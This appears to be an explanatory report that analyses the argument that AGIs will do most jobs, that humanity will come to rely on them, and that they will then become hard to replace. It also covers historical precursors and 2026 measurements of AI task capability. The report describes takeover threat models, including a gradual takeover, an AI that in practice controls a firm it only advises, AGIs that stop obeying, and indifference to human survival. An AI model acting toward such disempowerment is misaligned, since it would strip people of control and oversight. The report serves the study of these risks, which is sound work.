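# The argument that AGIs will do most jobs better than humans and gain power as humanity comes to rely on them

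## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. One of the oldest worries about such systems is that if they do most work better than people, societies will hand over more and more of it, come to rely on the machines, and eventually be unable to take the work back. People would give up control gradually, with a good reason at each step, so the machines would not need to rebel or seize anything.

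The argument appears in one paragraph of *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey article by Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Most of the article reviews proposals for making AGI safe, but it first sketches two arguments for thinking AGI dangerous. The first, which this report calls "the reliance argument", concerns humanity's dependence on AGIs. The second, "the sudden-jump argument", concerns AGIs that rapidly become far more numerous or more intelligent.

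Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, such as a chess program, which reaches human level only in its own domain. They draw a sharp line for simplicity and don't assume that reality divides so neatly. Their definition doesn't require an AGI to think like a person. They call a risk catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being across the globe and kill ten million people or more, and existential if it threatens human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work they cite for "existential risk", had defined the term more broadly to include a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world in which machines ran everything and people lived pleasantly would meet neither of Sotala and Yampolskiy's definitions of risk, though it might well meet Bostrom's.

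The survey also limits its focus to the danger that AGIs will behave in harmful ways their well-meaning owners never intended. It acknowledges, but does not concentrate on, the danger that whoever controls AGIs might gain overwhelming military, economic or political power.

### The four steps

The passage is only four sentences long. It breaks into four steps:

1. AGIs do most jobs better. AI has already made it possible to automate many jobs, and AGIs "should be capable of performing most jobs better than humans".
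2. Reliance grows. People hand over more of the work, and humanity becomes "increasingly reliant on AGIs".
3. AGIs gain influence. They "begin to wield more and more influence and power". They may start out as "subservient tools", but autonomous AGIs come to make a growing number of the decisions that humans used to make.
4. Replacement gets harder. It becomes "ever more difficult to replace the AGIs, even if they no longer remained subservient".

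Step 1 is about what AGIs can do, while step 2 is about how people choose to use them. Employers have a reason to switch to a machine when it does a job as well as a person for less money. For the rest of the argument to follow, people must rely on AGIs in the sense that withdrawing them would cause serious loss because nothing else can do the task as well. A hospital that uses software to draft every letter doesn't rely on it in this sense if its secretaries could take over again tomorrow.

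Step 3 is ambiguous. Later in the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that an AGI can "wield power" in two ways. It may make decisions directly, as a company's executive does, or it may carry out people's decisions in a way that leaves them reliant on it, as when it performs the countless low-level tasks that keep a corporation running. If the second meaning counts, reliance is already a form of power, and anyone who accepts step 2 has accepted step 3 by definition. But step 3 is then a rather weak claim, because people can depend completely on something that makes no decisions, as cities depend on their water pipes. The step is more worrying under the first meaning, in which autonomous systems make the choices, but the inference from doing the work to making the choices needs its own defence.

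Step 4 is conditional, as its "even if" shows. Sotala and Yampolskiy claim that if AGIs stopped obeying, people could no longer discard and replace them, as they would a bad tool, without unacceptable losses. They do not claim in this passage that AGIs will stop obeying. The four steps by themselves therefore describe the loss of a safeguard, and whether anyone will ever need it is a separate question.

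The support is also uneven. The two authors cite earlier work for the claim about jobs, but the passage has no citations for the three steps after it. The detailed discussion that follows covers automation, the ways AGIs might do harm, and how quickly they might become powerful. It makes no sustained case for why replacement should get harder, which is the most distinctive step of the reliance argument. The authors fairly call the whole thing a brief sketch, but the best-known short statement of the argument therefore defends that step least.

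A chain of this kind also becomes less likely to hold as steps are added. If each of the four steps had an 80 per cent chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent.

### From influence to catastrophe

The four steps don't explain how entrenched AGIs would cause ten million deaths, so the argument needs a further premise. Sotala and Yampolskiy supply one by suggesting that sufficiently powerful AGIs could threaten humanity without malice, because "mere indifference to human values", including human survival, could suffice. A powerful system that gave no weight to human survival might use up resources people need to live, much as a construction firm drains a pond without any hostility toward the frogs in it.

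The premise that an AGI would be indifferent to people is weaker than the premise that it would be hostile, and so easier to believe. Indifference is also separate from disobedience, since an AGI could follow its instructions exactly and still be indifferent to everything its owner forgot to mention, or refuse orders out of concern for people. The survey treats indifference as a real possibility partly because human values are complicated and hard to state precisely in a machine's goals. It adds that making only some AGIs safe would not be enough, since the unsafe ones could still do the damage. But it claims only that indifference "could be sufficient" for harm in a system that already has great power.

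### The sudden-jump argument

In the survey's other line of argument, AGIs gain power much faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe three ways this might happen. In a hardware overhang, computers become powerful before anyone knows how to write the software for general intelligence. When someone finds out how, enough cheap hardware already exists to run thousands or millions of AGIs. In a speed explosion, AGIs design faster computers, run on them, and so design the next generation sooner. In an intelligence explosion, an AGI designs a more intelligent successor, which designs a more intelligent one still. Copying makes each of these worse, because even software that was very expensive to develop costs little to duplicate.

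The extreme case is a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, leaving people hardly any time to notice and correct mistakes. The reliance argument doesn't require such speed. It would hold even if AGIs stayed at roughly human level for decades, provided they kept getting more of the work. People would then have plenty of time to react, so anyone making this argument has to explain why they would not use that time. Defenders of the sudden-jump argument instead have to explain how a machine could advance so far so fast, which is a question more about engineering than about institutions.

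Sotala discussed the relation between the two in a 2016 blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. Critics had said that fears about AI depend on a long series of events that all have to happen. Sotala replied that an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity by several routes, any one of which could be enough. Three are the sudden jumps just described. The fourth is a gradual shift of power, in which simple systems learn, receive upgrades and take on responsibilities until AI controls large parts of society, and the AI "might not remain docile forever". On his account, anyone who wants to keep AI under control has to block every route.

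The routes can also combine. An AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power might later find a way to make itself far more capable, and it would start from a strong position. The survey hints at this combination. It describes a possible takeoff that stays gentle for ten years, lulls everyone into complacency, and then turns hard after a hardware breakthrough. Its discussion of hardware overhang also mentions that people could become dependent on AGIs that did the vast majority of society's work.

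Sotala is right that a second route adds to the total risk. But it adds less than an independent route would, because the gradual route and the sudden ones all depend on the premise about indifference. Good evidence that AGIs reliably cared about people would weaken the case for all of them. The existence of other routes also doesn't support the four steps of the reliance argument, which must all hold for that route to be possible.

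By 2017 Sotala and Yampolskiy were describing a gradual route to power, in which normal economic mechanisms lead AGIs to carry out a rising share of economic tasks. A year later Sotala described it more concretely in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. In the scenario he calls "the gradual takeover", corporations, governments and individuals voluntarily turn functions over to narrow AI systems, some of which are upgraded to general intelligence, and the systems end up making all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then too much depends on the systems, and they make money. Sotala also describes an AI that officially only advises a company but in practice controls it, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk a job by going against it. He offers these scenarios as illustrations and gives no probabilities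 for them. He associates the gradual takeover with the lower of two levels of danger, in which AI has enough of an advantage to cause a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people but does not completely dominate the world.

### Butler, Wiener and Joy

The idea is more than 150 years old. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published a letter in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life that people are breeding, and predicts that humans will one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them", Butler writes. Sotala and Yampolskiy later used the word "subservient" to describe AGIs. It is hard to tell how serious Butler is, since his example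 of a vestigial organ in a machine is the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe.

Still, Butler already makes two parts of the reliance argument. First, he sees that people deepen their dependence willingly, devoting their lives to tending and improving machines because it is in their own interest. Second, he calls for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if anyone thinks this impossible, the impossibility proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is the earliest form of step 4, which holds that people have lost control once they can no longer go back. But being unable to give up a technology is too weak a test of servitude, because humanity could not have given up the plough in 1863 either, and few would say that people were servants of the plough.

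Butler did not expect a catastrophe at the time. The machines would need people to build, feed and repair them, so they would treat people kindly, as a farmer treats cattle. He thought humans would probably be better off. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) shows how his views shifted afterwards. In 1865 he described machines as extensions of the human body. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that market forces were making machines parasites on their makers, and that people who relied on them would degenerate. E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, based his 1909 story *The Machine Stops* on that fear. In it, people live underground and a single Machine meets all their bodily needs, until the apparatus that repairs it falls into disrepair. In Taylor and Dorin's summary of the plot, the disaster is a breakdown and the Machine never disobeys,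 so dependence can be deadly even when a machine has no goals of its own.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied Butler's prediction to computers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because a human made it. His first reason was speed. People may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished, when criticism is useless. His evidence was modest. Checkers programs that learned from experience were beating the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Sotala and Yampolskiy point to a later case in finance, the "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated trading contributed.

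Wiener's other reason bears directly on step 3. People want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help them, and also subservient, but Wiener held that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He pictured a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman, and supposed that the philosopher must often have run his master's affairs. The analogy is weaker for a machine that, unlike the philosopher, has no purposes of its own. Wiener's argument required only that machines outdo people at particular tasks, faster than people could follow, not that they surpass people in general. He still rated the brain far above the computers of his day in the higher areas of logic.

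The version closest to the survey's comes from Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, and Ahuja (2013) repeats part of it in *Man and Machine*. Kaczynski wrote that as society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, people will let machines take more decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones". Eventually, he argued, the decisions needed to keep the system running will be too complex for people to make intelligently. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also uses the passage, for its picture of humanity drifting into such dependence on machines that it has no practical choice but to accept their decisions. Butler explains this dependence by material interest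 and Wiener by speed, while Kaczynski explains it by the quality of the machines' decisions. Like Butler and Wiener, he offers reasoning rather than empirical evidence, and he assumes without saying so that the results will keep being better by human standards.

### What Hanson and Bostrom contribute

For step 1, Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several works, including *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article by the economist Robin Hanson in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Hanson argued that machines about as capable as people, and cheap to copy, would take over most paid work. He thought the most likely candidates were whole-brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains that behave as those brains would. The article supports the claim about jobs, except that Hanson's argument only requires machines to do most important mental tasks as well as people do, at a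 falling price, and not better.

Hanson also partly supported step 3, since he expected organisations to put "fast machine minds in key positions of authority" and to sideline slow human committees and regulators. But he did not expect catastrophe. He observed that wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups, and hardly ever between people who trade with, befriend and marry one another, so robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. He expected that human labour would no longer earn most income, but that owners of land and machine-related businesses would grow rich very quickly, and that a small part of this wealth would let humans live comfortably. Sotala and Yampolskiy report his scepticism.

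Hanson thus accepts much of the reliance argument's economics but rejects its conclusion. His reassurance depends partly on the machines he imagines, which are copies of human minds, chosen for being cooperative and productive, that gossip and fall in love. The premise about indifference concerns systems that may have none of these traits, and the AI systems of the 2020s are not emulations of anyone's brain. Humans in his scenario also stay comfortable only if they own assets and keep them. He held the forecast itself somewhat tentatively. On his blog, he noted that the published article opened "a bit too boldly" because it said he expected a change greater than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while his last draft had said only that an equally dramatic one might come.

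Sotala and Yampolskiy explain in a note that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came out after they had written their survey, and that the publication schedule left no time to take it properly into account. The book's eleventh chapter gives a fuller economic account than their four sentences. It deals with multipolar scenarios, Bostrom's term for futures in which no single agent controls the world, and compares human workers with the horses that engines displaced. The survey therefore cannot count as a summary of Bostrom on this subject, and its steps should not be attributed to his chapter.

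More recent writers have supplied some of the missing reasons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the main one is competition: managers hand decisions to AI because refusing would put them at an immediate economic disadvantage, the faster pace then requires still more AI, and people lose the skills they would need to take back control. The paper argues similarly that a state that removed AI from its military would be outmatched, so the AI has power without having seized any. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the worry beyond work to culture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) words the claim most carefully, saying that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper accepts that this outcome is not inevitable. Independent fallback systems, retained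 human expertise and rehearsed transitions can all make a system easier to switch off, so people can influence whether step 4 happens.

Each step can fail in its own way, so the strength of the argument depends on how well the steps hold up together. Step 1, on jobs, depends on the reasons to expect machines to beat people on quality and cost, and on how much work AI systems can already do. Step 2 depends partly on what happens to human wages, because people who still have useful work to do alongside better machines rely on those machines less and have more bargaining power. Step 3 depends on how doing the work turns into influence, and owning the machines is the obvious way people might stay in charge anyway. Step 4 needs reasons why AGIs would become harder to replace despite intervention by governments and the public. Whether AGIs would stay obedient bears on the "even if" in step 4 and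 on the premise about indifference.

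## Why should AGIs do most jobs better and more cheaply than people?

Machines have replaced and assisted workers for centuries, yet people still do most of the work that earns an income. Step 1 of the reliance argument therefore needs a reason why AGI would be different. Hanson offers one in an article for IEEE Spectrum, starting by picturing all tasks as a stretch of land. The height of each point represents how much better people are than machines at that task. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground, the tasks that machines do best are under the sea, and people and machines are equally good at the tasks along the shore. When machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises and covers more tasks.

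The roboticist Hans Moravec used this image before Hanson did. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks too within about half a century. Hanson adds that a small rise in the water covers only a few more tasks on a steep slope, but a great many at once on a wide plateau.

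In an earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson gives each job a number *a*, the amount a person produces at that job relative to one computer. If the person costs *w* and the computer costs *c* over the same period, the computer is cheaper whenever *a* is less than *w/c*. In his main numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, so *w/c* doubles every two years if wages hold steady. If *a* ranged from 10 to 10,000 across jobs, computers would take about twenty years to go from being cheaper at the first of these jobs to being cheaper at all of them, but if it ranged only from 10 to 20, they would take two. Computers only have to keep getting cheaper for this to happen, so it doesn't depend on anyone inventing machine intelligence on a particular date.

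Hanson expected a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were whole-brain emulations, because a copy of a human brain would have roughly human strengths and weaknesses and would become competitive at nearly everything at about the same time. The AI systems of the 2020s learn from data instead, and their abilities are far more uneven, so this part of his argument does not automatically apply to them. AI might take over jobs a few at a time. Something like a plateau could still occur if many jobs required the same missing ability, such as working reliably for weeks without supervision, but it is a guess that they do, and Hanson's argument does not establish it.

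### Copying and the other advantages of digital minds

Hanson's argument about copying holds up much better now that the technology has changed. He supposed that the first machine mind might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy "perhaps thousands or less". Firms would train a few machines intensively and copy the best, so educating one more worker would cost no more than a software update. The figures are guesses, but the reasoning does not depend on emulation. Moravec had already made the same point about ordinary trained software in 1998, observing that speech-recognition programs took months or years to train, yet each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and the main expense of another copy is the computer time to run it.

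People are slow and expensive to produce compared with AGIs. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) put the cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and most people need two or three decades before they can do productive work. An employer of machines could add workers within hours and drop them when demand fell. Hanson thought this flexibility alone could double or quadruple the rate of economic growth.

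Copying is one of ten advantages that Bostrom lists in the third chapter of *Superintelligence*. The research project AI Impacts has republished the list as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Some of the advantages concern hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Human working memory holds only four or five items, and brains, unlike microprocessors, tire after a few hours. Other advantages concern software. Engineers can edit a program and test the result, identical copies can share a single goal, and a billion copies could pool their memories every hour, so that each had everything the others had learned.

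Raw speed figures overstate the machine's advantage, because a brain does an enormous amount in parallel and a processor cycle accomplishes very little. Adding processors doesn't always help much either. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, by which a program that can do a fraction *f* of its work in parallel runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster on *n* processors. If *f* is 95 per cent, a thousand processors make the program only about 20 times faster. But even a small speed advantage can help a machine win a job. Sotala points out that a mind just 10 per cent faster than an equally skilled rival would gain more than a month every year.

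Sotala also warns that copying depends on enough hardware, and that nearly all the non-hardware advantages depend on minds being easy to modify. Trained models meet the second condition only partly. Developers can retrain them and compare versions, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes their contents as a mass of inscrutable numbers, so nobody can edit a skill the way a programmer edits a line of code. Copies share what they learned in training, but what one copy learns on the job does not automatically reach the rest. The economists Christian Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe current models as snapshots fixed at training time, though they expect continual learning to remove this limit. Emulations, by contrast, would have started with a person's skills and common sense, but Bostrom thought the first generation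 could not swap memories directly, and they would have got bored. Sotala's remedy for boredom, taken from earlier work by Carl Shulman, was to save a copy of the mind while it was rested and restore it whenever the running one grew tired.

### Why generality pays

Narrow AI already has some of these advantages, since anyone can copy a chess program. But Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that a narrow system often needs major changes, or even a complete redesign, for each new task, whereas an AGI could learn many kinds of task without much re-engineering.

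An employer should compare a worker's pay with the full cost of getting acceptable work from a machine. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) divides that cost into computing, including failed attempts, and the human time spent reviewing and correcting the output. Firms also have to recover the fixed cost of setting the system up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm employs ten people in a specialised role at $60,000 a year each, and that any system lasts five years. Adapting a task-specific system to the role costs $3 million. A general system costs $5 billion to develop, but its developer sells it for 5,000 such roles, each with ten workers, and adapting it to one role costs only $50,000. Moravec estimated that a universal machine might use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one, so in this example the general system costs ten times as much to run. Checking takes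 a tenth of a worker's time with either system.

| Cost per position per year | Task-specific system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of development | none | $20,000 |
| Adaptation to the role | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| Running cost | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Human checking | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$67,000** | **$37,000** |

The task-specific system costs more than the worker, and the general one costs much less, even though it is far less efficient to run. The general system's price could fall to $19,000 if its developer found ten times as many customers. For very common jobs, however, the task-specific system is cheaper, at only $7,600 per position in a role with 1,000 workers. Task-specific systems would therefore keep the most common jobs, and general ones would take the thousands of small roles that nobody could afford to automate separately. If checking the general system's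 work took half of a worker's time, the system would cost $61,000 and the firm would keep its staff.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) supports the main mechanism with a model calibrated on computer vision. When many firms share one AI service, its fixed costs are spread over many more users. But the model also complicates step 1. Automating a task completely costs disproportionately more than automating part of it, so in many cases the cheapest arrangement is a machine and a person together. According to the paper, such collaboration is likely to last. However, the model is calibrated on only one technology, and the point at which full automation pays will move as costs fall.

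Sotala and Yampolskiy add that each success of narrow AI makes a general system more valuable. As narrow systems take over routine tasks, work that needs adaptability becomes a growing share of the economy. For example, a product might cost $100 to make, half of it for routine work and half for adaptable work. If automation cuts the routine half to $5, adaptable work rises from 50 per cent of the cost to 91 per cent, although nobody is doing any more of it. Any further large saving has to come from adaptable work, where a general system would be useful. The potential gains are very large. Hanson reckoned that wages directly took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and Aguirre describes AI companies as competing for a share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year.

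This is a good explanation of why companies would spend heavily on trying to build AGI, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed. A strong incentive to cure a disease doesn't make the disease curable. Also, the share of adaptable work grows only if customers can't easily do without it. If they can, they may buy more of the cheap automated product instead, as people did when factory clothes became cheap and they stopped paying for tailoring.

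### Better at the task, better at the job

Step 1 is about *jobs*, but Sotala and Yampolskiy defend it under the heading that most *tasks* will be automated. The difference is considerable, since the US Department of Labor's occupational database lists 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks, or about 18 tasks per occupation. Suppose a machine performs each of 18 tasks acceptably 97 per cent of the time, its failures are independent, and one failure spoils the result. It would complete all 18 without a failure only about 58 per cent of the time. A person who was slightly worse at every task but noticed and repaired mistakes could easily be the better employee.

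A single step can also prevent a whole task from being automated. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) gives the example of a task with five actions, four of which are trivial text generation and one of which is either physical or too legally risky to hand to a machine. An average would rate the task 80 per cent automatable, but the paper scores it by its least automatable action, which gives zero. That is probably too strict, since a person could do the difficult action and leave the other four to the machine, but it is a better guide than the average to whether the firm can do without the person.

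In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automation depends on both how many tasks AI can do and how those tasks are arranged in the workflow. A machine can take on five suitable steps in a row as one block, but if the same steps are scattered among human ones, someone has to hand over the work and explain the context each time. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) concludes that ratings that treat tasks as independent will systematically misjudge which jobs are at risk.

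These points make it harder to infer from tasks to jobs, but they don't mean that jobs are permanently safe, because employers decide what a job consists of. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) explains that AI can lead firms to split jobs up and regroup the pieces even when it fully automates none of the tasks. If ten people each spend a tenth of their time on something no machine can do, their employer could give all of that work to one person and the rest to a machine. The machine would then replace nine workers without being better than any of them at the whole of the old job. The gap between task and job should also shrink as systems approach AGI, because a general system would need to be able to keep track of a project and switch between its parts. Measurements are needed to show how well current systems can do this.

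### What could keep people in their jobs?

The economist Anton Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, assumes that AGI arrives and that capable robots soon follow, and asks why anyone would still employ people. He gives eight reasons, four of which he regards as temporary: slow production and adoption, unwritten knowledge, lack of trust in machines, and the law. The other four, which are more deeply rooted, are the wish for authentic human contact, the appeal of human performers, religion, and the need for people to judge whether AI systems are behaving as people want. The temporary reasons directly affect whether machines can take over jobs, while preferences for human service matter mostly for wages.

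Some of the knowledge a job requires is in no manual, such as how hard to press on a worn gear. Korinek concedes that machines would need practice to acquire it, and that they might be slow to learn small trades like restoring antique clocks. But he argues that passing such knowledge to a machine will probably still be quicker than passing it to another person, and that it only has to be done once. This is persuasive where machines can practice easily and mistakes show up at once, but less so where nobody can say clearly what counts as success. Catalini and colleagues report an argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu that tasks are very hard to automate when they depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success to learn from.

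The copying argument only partly applies to physical work. A robot plumber's skill can be copied overnight, but somebody has to manufacture, deliver and repair each robot. Korinek expected in 2024 that robots able to do any human task would probably take more than five years, and that AGI would design them if people had not managed it first. Those robots would still have to be built, so there could be a long period in which machines do most office work while people still do much of the lifting, fixing and nursing. That would slow step 1 but do little to preserve human control, since most of the decisions that run a large organisation are office work.

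Adoption takes time even when a machine is clearly cheaper, partly because customers and employees have long-standing relationships. Korinek expects the delay to be shortest where competition is strongest, so consultants and car workers would lose their jobs before civil servants. Such delays give people longer to prepare for relying on AGIs, but don't change whether that reliance happens.

The law is a firmer barrier, since politicians, judges and company officers must be natural persons, and many medical and legal services require a licensed human. But Korinek also foresees professionals who serve as a "human veneer", passing on a machine's diagnosis or advice because they know their own judgement would often make it worse. A doctor who does this still has a job, a salary and legal responsibility, but the patient's treatment depends on the machine. So even if the law protects doctors' jobs,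 reliance on machines can grow unless the law also requires doctors to be able to work without them.

### People as checkers

Catalini and colleagues think that the lasting human role will be to check what machines produce. Their model compares the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification depends on human time, and they set it equal to the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, and divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code will not compile, but an investor in a start-up may wait years to find out whether the decision was sound, and somebody remains liable for any undetected mistake in the meantime. Experience speeds up the judgement but also raises the wage. If an expert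 has twice the experience and three times the pay, checking costs 50% more.

Work falls into four kinds, depending on whether machines can do it cheaply and whether people can afford to check the results. Automation is safe when both are true. Where machines are expensive, people keep the work, whether or not others can easily check it. Work that machines do cheaply but people cannot afford to check is dangerous to automate. Catalini and colleagues expect this last category to grow, because computing expands much faster than the supply of experienced people.

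They also expect the supply of experts to shrink. Beginners have traditionally learned by doing routine work, and if machines do it instead, fewer beginners will become experts. Experts who correct a machine's output also produce the data that trains its successor. The paper cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the claim about beginners, although it measures jobs rather than expertise, and the fall would have to last for many years before it caused a shortage of senior staff. The paper suggests that realistic simulated practice could replace some of the lost training.

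Catalini and colleagues object to having one AI check another because systems with similar training share blind spots, so the checker may approve mistakes it would have made itself. This is a good reason not to rely on near-identical models, but it has less force where a mechanical test exists, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line. Their model counts any check that becomes measurable as machine work, so the claim that people remain the bottleneck is partly true by definition. The human share is whatever nobody has yet learned to measure, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will stay large.

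The most important result for the reliance argument is that firms may use machines unchecked when checking is too expensive. Catalini and colleagues argue that this will often be profitable, since the firm collects the savings while much of the risk falls on others. Firms could instead keep people in the job, as the employer in the cost example did, and liability rules that made firms pay for the harm would weaken the incentive to use unchecked machines. Without such rules, reliance can begin before step 1 is strictly true. A machine may get a job that a careful person would do better, because its mistakes come to light late or cost somebody else money.

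## How much work can AI systems already do?

The AI systems of late 2026 already do enough paid work to provide evidence on step 1, whether or not they count as AGIs. The most useful evidence comes from comparing them with people who do the work for a living, on tasks that resemble those people's jobs. Such comparisons are scarce because AI systems are easiest to test on tasks with a definite right answer, and many of the tasks people are paid to do don't have one.

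### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability as a "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. The horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour.

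To find the horizon, METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a simple form, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, but most employers would want better odds. If *b* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80 per cent chance of success on a task that takes a person about seven hours, and a 98 per cent chance on one that takes about 33 minutes.

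*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The METR team estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. METR (2026) had earlier estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On the coding and optimisation tasks in the November tests, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

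People disagree about how far this carries over to ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people who set the times were a small, biased sample. METR had already listed some limitations of its original tasks: a computer could score every answer, nobody had to deal with other agents, and few mistakes had serious consequences. These limitations matter a good deal for step 1, since a job usually involves colleagues, customers and mistakes that do have serious consequences.

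METR's data measure how fast models are improving on these tasks more reliably than how good they are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it hardly affects the recent gains, which lie well beyond 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,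 which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if more capable people attempted the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

### Research inside the AI companies

OpenAI's researchers have given real assignments to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a computer without waiting for instructions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly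 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

The best models thus have an even chance on METR tasks of 27 hours, but slightly less than an even chance on OpenAI tasks of two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at an 80 per cent success rate. He estimates that AI can manage real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous and impossible assignments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's times represent a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who already knows the code might be as much as ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, which seems right, since a test designer has to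 remove most of the mess before a computer can score the answers.

Naam also argues that AI's ability to do real work is growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. This is harder to establish, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the agents improved. If they gave the agents harder work, the success rate would understate the progress. The article also reports that, according to researchers, people came up with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although one specialist credited an agent with important ideas. Even so, when OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median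 answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. Nobody had to act on these answers, but they suggest that people can come close to relying on agents, in the sense of step 2, while the agents still fail at about half of short research tasks.

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents did less work than its researchers. By September, they did 3.1 hours of work for every hour of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The agents helped write code and run experiments, but they rarely did high-level planning.

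METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to assess how much AI speeds up the company's research as a whole. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that share from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Further gains may be harder to get, because as agents do more of the work, researchers spend a growing share of their time on tasks that resist automation. A shortage of computing power could also hold up experiments.

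### Work without a clear right answer

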